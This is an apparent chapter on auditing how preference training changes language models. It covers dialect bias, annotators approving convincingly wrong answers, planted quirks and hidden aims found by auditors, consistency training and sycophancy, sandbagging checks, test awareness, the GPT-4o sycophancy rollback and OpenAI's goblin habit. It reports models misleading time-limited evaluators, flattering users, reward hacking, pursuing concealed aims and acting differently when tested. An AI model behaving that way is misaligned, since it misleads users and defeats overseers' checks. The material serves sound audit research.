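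After DPO on Llama 3, the trait scores for matched texts rose by 0.175 on average, so a typical trait became about 19% more likely after the dialect version relative to the standard one. This rise alone doesn't show that the model became more hostile, because "kind" and "rude" could both have risen by that amount. A better measure is how the scores vary with the favourability of the traits, and that relation barely changed.

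The same caution applies to Llama 3 Instruct, the version with Meta's full post-training. Its scores were the flattest on matched texts, but nearly all were below zero, so most traits had become associated with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues read this as a new bias. It could also mean the model was less likely to continue the dialect texts with any of the listed adjectives. Subtracting the average score from each trait's score would separate a general shift from a preference for particular traits.

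Barnhart and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to translate about 75,000 HH samples into African American English and trained on the translations. Scores for matched texts rose by 0.157 on average, and by 0.106 when only half the data was in dialect, but the overall pattern again persisted. Each translated pair still compared answers to a single prompt, so the training did not directly penalize scoring the two dialects differently.

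The comparison by Barnhart and colleagues is better evidence about preference training than the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, but it doesn't reproduce the concealment. Overt bias changed more than covert bias, yet in all the models they compared, the traits most associated with African Americans were unfavourable on average even when the prompt named the group. The measurement of overt bias was noisy because a language has few names for a racial group, whereas thousands of dialect texts are available. All the training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and full training might have changed more. The results support the claim that ordinary safety labels do little about covert prejudice. The GPT-3.5 comparison is still the main evidence that they also remove overt prejudice.

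### Checking answers against the truth

Some failures stay hidden because annotators can't detect them. If annotators have three minutes to judge an answer about a long document, they will catch a clumsy mistake but may accept a fluent one. Training on their labels then teaches the model not to show the kinds of mistakes they catch.

The exact solution for the trained model shows how this happens. Suppose half of a starting model's answers are correct, 35% are obviously wrong and 15% are convincingly wrong. Obvious errors score 1.5 points less than correct answers. In the first case below, convincing errors score the same as correct answers. In the second, they score one point more because they sound certain. Training uses β = 1, and all the numbers are invented.

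| Answers | Correct | Convincingly wrong | Obviously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| After, convincing errors score the same | 69% | 21% | 11% |
| After, convincing errors score one point more | 51% | 41% | 8% |

In the first case, training cuts the error rate from 50% to 31%, but annotators who notice only the obvious errors would think it had fallen from 35% to 11%. In the second case, they would see an even larger improvement, although the model is barely more accurate than before and four in five of its mistakes are now ones they can't recognise.

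This is a systematic error, so more labels from annotators with the same three minutes won't correct it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that RLHF made models better at persuading human evaluators who worked under a time limit, but not better at the tasks. Nobody had asked the models to deceive. The reward did not separate approval from accuracy, and approval was easier to raise.

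To look for this effect, an auditor needs questions with answers that can be checked independently, such as programs that must pass hidden tests or questions about a text with an agreed answer. The same evaluators should judge answers from the SFT model and the preference-trained model under the original time limit, without knowing which model wrote them. The auditor then compares three figures:

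- **Accuracy:** the share of answers that are really correct.
- **Approval:** the share that the evaluators accept.
- **False approval:** the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accept.

Suppose an SFT model and a preference-trained model each give 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. Evaluators accept 85 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones from the SFT model, and 90 and 55 from the preference-trained model. Both models are 50% accurate, but approval rises from 57.5% to 72.5% and false approval rises from 30% to 55%. With 100 wrong answers per model, the 95% interval for the increase in false approval is about 12 to 38 points, so even this small test would be informative. Refusals need a separate count because they can also hide wrong answers.

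False approval can rise without the model learning a new way to mislead evaluators. Training may have removed the mistakes that were easy to spot and left those that are harder to detect, as in the first case in the table. The auditor can tell the difference by measuring convincing errors as a share of all answers. In the first case, that share grows from 15% to 21% only because the probability of the removed mistakes shifts to the remaining answers, while in the second it nearly triples.

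As another check, the developer can give some evaluators much more time. If an hour of reading brings their verdicts close to the independent answers, paying for longer reviews can improve the labels. If it doesn't, the task needs specialists or an automatic test.

### Looking inside the model

A model's activations may still show traces of a failure after its answers no longer do. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues reported that DPO made a language model less toxic but left the underlying toxic features in place. Later researchers have disputed their account of how DPO reduces toxicity. The dispute matters for an audit because, if the change is spread over many parts of the model, checking only the few features most closely linked to toxic words would miss most of it.

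A surviving feature is also limited evidence of a hidden failure, because a model needs some representation of abuse to recognise an insult and decline to repeat it. Removing every trace of the concept could make the model less safe. The auditor has to show that the feature still pushes the model towards abusive answers, for instance by changing the feature's activity in a controlled experiment and measuring the effect on the output.

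To compare two models, researchers can train one sparse autoencoder on the activations of both. Each feature in this shared dictionary then has two strengths, one for each model, and a simple ratio shows where it belongs:

share = strength in trained model / (strength in base model + strength in trained model)

A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A share near 0 suggests that training removed it, and a share near 1 suggests that training introduced it. If a feature for insults has a strength of 0.8 in the base model and 0.7 in the trained model, its share is 0.47, so training left it largely intact.

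Features that appear exclusive to one model are less reliable evidence than features that appear in both. The autoencoder's penalty on active features can push a feature's weak strength in one model to zero, which makes a shared feature look exclusive to the other. The autoencoder can also represent the same concept with different features in the two models. An auditor should therefore run the text that activates a seemingly missing feature through both models and look for the concept by other means before concluding that training removed it.

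How well such methods work also depends on how the failure got into the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Model Organism Lottery* using model organisms, which are models trained to have a known quirk. Their models had about a billion parameters, and the three quirks were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a model showed it about equally often.

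The researchers then looked for the quirks with four techniques, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Across the trained models, the oracle led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The average was only 10.8% when the quirk had been worked into the original DPO data, as a real flaw in preference data would be, and 16.3% when models had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

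The ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the technique and the model family. Generating the training data differently also changed the results, even when the quirk appeared just as often. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so these differences probably aren't noise. However, the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to detect in most versions.

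These results make a negative finding much less reassuring. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden failure, and uses a technique that would find it 11% of the time. If the technique finds nothing, the chance falls only to 47%. With a technique that finds 90% of such failures, it would fall to 9%. Before relying on a negative result, an auditor should therefore plant a harmless quirk using the same preference data and training recipe, and check that the technique can find it.

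Szablewski and colleagues' test was harder than many audits in one respect, because the investigator didn't know what to look for. Someone who has examples of the base model's failure can search for it directly. The techniques also worked best when the researchers could compare the quirky model with its predecessor. In an audit of RLHF, that predecessor is the SFT model, so an outsider with only the final model can't make the comparison. The models were small and their quirks harmless, so detection rates may differ for a large model with a serious failure.

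### Giving both models the same further training

If preference training has only hidden a failure, later training on something else might uncover it. Researchers can test this by giving the base model and the preference-trained model the same further training. If the failure then becomes equally common in both, the suppression was shallow. If it stays rarer in the preference-trained model, the suppression was at least strong enough to survive that training.

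*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated samples, often by fine-tuning it on its own selected answers. One method samples three answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest average probability per token. Another asks the model to improve its first draft.

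The researchers first made several models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on about 20 greatest common divisor problems in which a user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones. The researchers then measured how often each model accepted a wrong answer before and after consistency training.

The sycophancy rate rose by 19.8 percentage points for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and fell by 0.2 points for the instruct version, which had been through Meta's post-training. The paper prints both numbers with a percent sign, but it defines the change as one rate minus another. Each figure is an average of 25 runs, with five random seeds for each of five training methods.

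Africa and Mani conclude that RLHF strongly protects against sycophancy. Their result fits the idea that post-training can change more than a model's surface behaviour, but their experiment has several weaknesses as a test of it.

The first fine-tuning step had already made both models sycophantic, so the experiment measured how this induced sycophancy grew, not whether earlier sycophancy returned. But if about 20 arithmetic problems in that step were enough to make the instruct model agree with wrong answers, its earlier resistance can't have been very deep, at least on arithmetic.

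The models may also have started from different rates of sycophancy. The average rate across all models was 77.6% before consistency training, but the paper doesn't report each model's rate. The base model must have started at about 80% or below, since it rose by 19.8 points. If the instruct model started at 97%, it had almost no room to rise. Training that takes a model from 60% to 80% multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 2.7, and the same increase in odds takes a model from 97% to only 98.9%. Reporting the change in odds and the starting rates would largely solve this problem.

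The Llama base model seems to have been the exception. The paper's averages imply that sycophancy rose by only about 0.3 points on average in the other three models, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS 20B. If the model names are exact, Gemma and Mistral were also base models, so a lack of post-training can't by itself explain a 20-point rise.

The term "RLHF" is also too narrow here, because the instruct version had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. The comparison can't show which stage made the difference, let alone whether human labels did. The protection was specific to sycophancy. The rate of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, fell by similar amounts in the base model (16.0 points) and the instruct model (14.9).

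The kind of further training also matters. In a control experiment on four models, fine-tuning on each model's single most likely answer lowered sycophancy by only 0.7 points. When a public reward model picked the best of several answers for fine-tuning, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average rise was just 1.5 points. A model that stays honest after one kind of further training may therefore change under another. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reduced sycophancy in earlier research because the models in those studies already gave mostly honest answers.

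A better test would skip the step that plants the failure. The auditor would fine-tune the original base, SFT and preference-trained models on the same neutral examples and measure the failure rate after, say, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples. If the base model's rate stays near 30% while the preference-trained model's rate climbs from 2% to 19%, the earlier training mostly concealed the failure. If the preference-trained model's rate rises only from 2% to 3%, the suppression has survived this much neutral training, which is decent evidence that the failure was removed.

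The auditor should also test general ability at each step, because a damaged model can appear to have lost a failure. In Africa and Mani's study, the two methods that reduced reward hacking most, by 55 and 48 points, had average MMLU scores of 28% and 26%. Random guessing scores 25%, so part of the improvement may have come from models that had lost most of their general ability.

### Searching for an aim nobody has named

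All of these tests start from a known failure of the base model. A trained model can also pursue an aim that the auditor hasn't thought of. An aim that comes from the reward itself is especially hard to spot, because the reward model will score the model's answers highly.

Marks and colleagues tested this situation in a blind audit in 2025. They planted in a model the aim of exploiting known biases of reward models, then asked teams of auditors to find out what was wrong with it. According to Szablewski and colleagues, teams identified the aim by several techniques, including inspecting the features that a sparse autoencoder found active in the model. This inspection requires access to the model's activations, so a customer who can only send prompts and read replies could not repeat it.

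The audit shows that people can find a hidden aim without being told what it is, which tests on known failures can't establish. But its success may not carry over to aims that arise by accident. Szablewski and colleagues got little useful signal from sparse autoencoders on their own small models, and the quirks they had worked into ordinary preference data were among the hardest to find with other techniques. To learn how much to trust an internal audit, a developer could have one team plant an aim through the company's real preference data and ask another team to find it. Repeating this with several aims, and with some models that have none, would show how often the auditors miss a planted aim and how often they report one that isn't there.

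## Judging a model whose preference data are private

Most of the checks described so far require the preference pairs, the checkpoints between training stages or the means to retrain the model. Outsiders usually have none of these for a leading commercial model. They can still compare the model's answers over time, test a suspected cause on open models and read the developer's reports closely, but their conclusions have to allow for the missing evidence.

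### What outsiders can see

Open human preference data are especially scarce. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them. In the slides for *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he says "very few" rather than none. The closest example he names is NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

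The obstacles are partly commercial. Lambert estimates that a fairly small contract for human labels costs about $500,000, and vendors' default terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data. Labs also rarely publish their labelling instructions. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it.

Other materials can partly make up for the missing preference data. Open base and instruct pairs, such as the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, show the start and end of post-training but not the stages between. Fully open recipes such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 include those stages and the data, but their preference labels are synthetic and so help little in studying human ones. Some public reward models, including the three that Shapira and colleagues tested, learned from human comparisons. They can stand in for a company's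 private reward model but may differ from it a good deal.

Outsiders don't even have the final weights of the newest commercial models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all available only through the vendors' servers.

### Earlier checkpoints in system cards

A system card is the report on safety and capability tests that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. Anthropic says that crowd workers help with "preference selection" and describes its standards for their pay and welfare, but doesn't explain there what it asks them to prefer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the training summary in the next card, from November 2026, had no meaningful changes.

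Developers often compare a new model with their previous release. The alignment results Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for instance, compare OpenAI's new models with GPT-6 Astra. Such a comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the base model and the SFT data may have changed too.

A few reports do cover versions other than the released model. Anthropic checked 1,000 test transcripts for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in Claude Opus 4.6, including some from two partially trained snapshots, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Pooling the snapshots helps to find a behaviour but doesn't show at which stage of training it appeared. METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of covert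 influence campaigns on a helpful-only variant, which is not a base model.

OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it can't show how often a base model flatters users. OpenAI's 2023 calibration test of GPT-4 is closer to what an auditor needs, because it compared the model before and after post-training.

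### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change could at best hide the tendency, because it didn't change the model's weights.

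OpenAI gave its first explanation on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail and a more tentative diagnosis. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

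The two accounts don't quite agree. In the first, OpenAI says it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, while in the second it describes a reward that the update introduced. Both can be true if OpenAI previously used the ratings in training another way, but it doesn't explain the difference.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that labels from the person who wrote the prompt, such as a thumbs-up, encourage sycophancy most. Lambert lists the same issue among the open questions about preference data and credits John Schulman with inspiring it. But these ratings are also useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

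The harm such a signal does depends on its weight. OpenAI gives no weights in either account, so all the numbers in this example are invented. An SFT model agrees with users' false beliefs 20% of the time. The primary reward favours correction, with a gap of −1, and the reward from user feedback favours agreement, with a gap of +1.5. The developer adds the two rewards with weights that sum to one.

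| Second reward signal | Combined gap | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 8% | 1% |
| User feedback, 30% weight | −0.25 | 16% | 11% |
| User feedback, 50% weight | +0.25 | 24% | 35% |
| A signal with no lean, 50% weight | −0.5 | 13% | 5% |

With identical ratings, training can lower or raise agreement depending on the weight. The last row matters for the GPT-4o case because its second signal doesn't favour agreement. The signal only dilutes the primary reward, yet at β = 3 the model agrees with false beliefs about four times as often as it would without it. Users who noticed more flattery than in the previous version could have been seeing the effect of dilution, biased ratings or both.

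### Why the tests before release missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users, suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the good evaluation and A/B test results and launched the model.

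The A/B test was poor protection against this fault. OpenAI lists its measures as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test relied partly on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up ratings should score well on such a test. The expert testers were a more independent check, so even a vague complaint from them was worth taking seriously.

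OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, offer some users an optional early trial, and describe known limitations with each update. Most of these measures are meant to catch a bad model before release. The promise most directly about the data is in the first account, where OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

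### What the episode establishes about the data

The change arrived with the update, and OpenAI reversed it by restoring the old version, so the update as a whole very likely caused it. The effects of the update's parts are much harder to separate. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says each part may have contributed. It has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. It published no sycophancy rate for any version and no result for the update without the thumbs reward.

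OpenAI may have had much of what it needed for a better test. It says it usually tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it probably had versions with a single change and could have tested each for sycophancy. Because the fault may appear only when several changes are combined, it would be more useful to test versions of the full update that each leave out one change. For the three changes OpenAI names, that would take three extra training runs, plus repeats.

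Even a clear result from those runs would not show how the fault arose. Without knowing how often the base and SFT models show it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the update revealed an old tendency, introduced a new one or just stopped suppressing one that earlier GPT-4o versions still had.

### The goblin mentions

OpenAI traced a later fault much further. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to a reward designed to encourage "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could select. (Bhalla and colleagues planted a similar habit on purpose in their experiment.)

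The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with that personality as without it. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of this, so the investigators also checked how the rewards scored outputs for the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

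That percentage is limited evidence because OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the score differences. It could come from as few as 21 datasets, 16 of them positive, and a reward with no preference would produce at least 16 positives out of 21 by chance 1.3% of the time. The investigators also noticed this reward while looking over several rewards, which makes a chance result more likely.

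Changes during training are better evidence. The reward applied only to samples with the Nerdy instructions, but as goblin mentions rose in those samples, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. OpenAI also found many examples with creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Model outputs had gone back into training, so a later model could learn by imitation a habit that one reward had encouraged. An auditor who looked only at the later model's preference labels could easily miss where the habit began.

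OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and OpenAI gives no rate for a model trained entirely after these changes. It also doesn't say whether human labels, a model acting as judge or a written rubric produced the Nerdy reward. The case is good evidence that a narrow reward can change behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't support firm conclusions about the quality of human preference data.

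### A procedure for outsiders

An outsider should first compare whatever versions of the model are available. For an open model, these are the base, SFT and preference-trained checkpoints, tested under the protocol for fair comparison. For a closed model, the outsider should run a fixed set of prompts on every release and keep the answers, because developers withdraw models. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for only about four days.

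The test settings need some care. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt on its website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, so a test on the website measures the effects of those instructions as well as the training. Matching the sampling settings may be impossible because, according to TecAdmin, users can't switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic advises leaving out the temperature setting.

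Some prompts should also look like everyday use, because recent models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. OpenAI cautions in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Next, the outsider can test several public reward models with pairs of answers that differ in the suspected behaviour but match in length and tone. Two reward models trained on the same human comparisons provide little more evidence than one. The outsider should then write down a specific forecast before testing the closed model. A correct forecast that sycophancy will rise on relationship advice and fall on geography is more informative than a correct forecast that it will rise somewhere, because the specific forecast was more likely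 to fail.

The third step is to reproduce the effect on an open model. For the GPT-4o case, a researcher could start from the SFT version of OLMo 3 and combine a reward fitted to HelpSteer with one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, whose voters also write the prompts. Runs with the Arena reward at 0%, 30% and 50% weight would test the effect of the votes, and a run with an uninformative second reward would test the effect of simply diluting the HelpSteer reward. If real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were available, the researcher could also train with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Lambert mentions for feedback on single answers. A positive result would show that the mechanism can work, but the outcome might still have been different with OpenAI's data, reward model and weights.

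The last step is to grade the claim that the data caused the failure:

- **Consistent with the data:** the known facts about the data fit the behaviour, but nobody has published a measurement of what the data or the reward favours.
- **Predicted by the data:** a measurement of the labels or the reward gives the direction of the change, and a comparison of versions agrees.
- **Shown by retraining:** someone changed only the suspected data or reward, trained the same model again and got a different rate from a suitable control.

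| Claim | Grade | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The thumbs reward made GPT-4o more sycophantic | Consistent | What the ratings favoured, and a version without them |
| The Nerdy reward spread goblin mentions | Predicted | A model trained again without the reward |
| Faulty preference pairs made OLMo 2 7B comply with more harmful requests | Shown by retraining | Repeated runs to measure the size of the effect |

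The goblin claim barely meets the standard for its grade, because OpenAI measured the reward after it had seen the behaviour. A reproduction on an open model can make a claim about GPT-4o more credible, but can't raise it to the top grade, because that grade is only for claims about the model that someone retrained.

### Records that would allow a firmer verdict

A developer who wanted outsiders to check its claims would have to disclose these records:

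- **Annotator instructions,** with the date of every change. Without them, an auditor can't tell a biased annotator from one who did as asked.
- **Individual labels,** with a code in place of each annotator's name and the original ratings. Early Anthropic annotators used an eight-point scale, but reward model training kept only which answer won.
- **Filtering rules and the discarded data.** Lambert says teams often throw away much of the first batches from a vendor, so the data a company bought can differ a lot from the data it used.
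- **The source of each prompt and answer,** including which model wrote the answers and whether the person who wrote the prompt also judged them.
- **The reward signals,** with their weights, the optimisation strength and the rule that turns a thumbs-up into a score.
- **Checkpoints by stage,** or at least results for the base, SFT, preference-trained and released models on the same prompts.

For GPT-4o, the last two items would settle more than the ratings themselves, provided the checkpoints included a version trained without the thumbs reward.

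Some of these records can't be public. Thumbs ratings belong to private conversations, and a vendor's contract may forbid releasing paid labels unless the developer negotiates that right before buying them. A company could instead let outside evaluators study the records on its premises and publish only the evaluators' results. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators. To test the claim about thumbs ratings, evaluators would need access to the reward data and enough computing time to retrain the model without those ratings.
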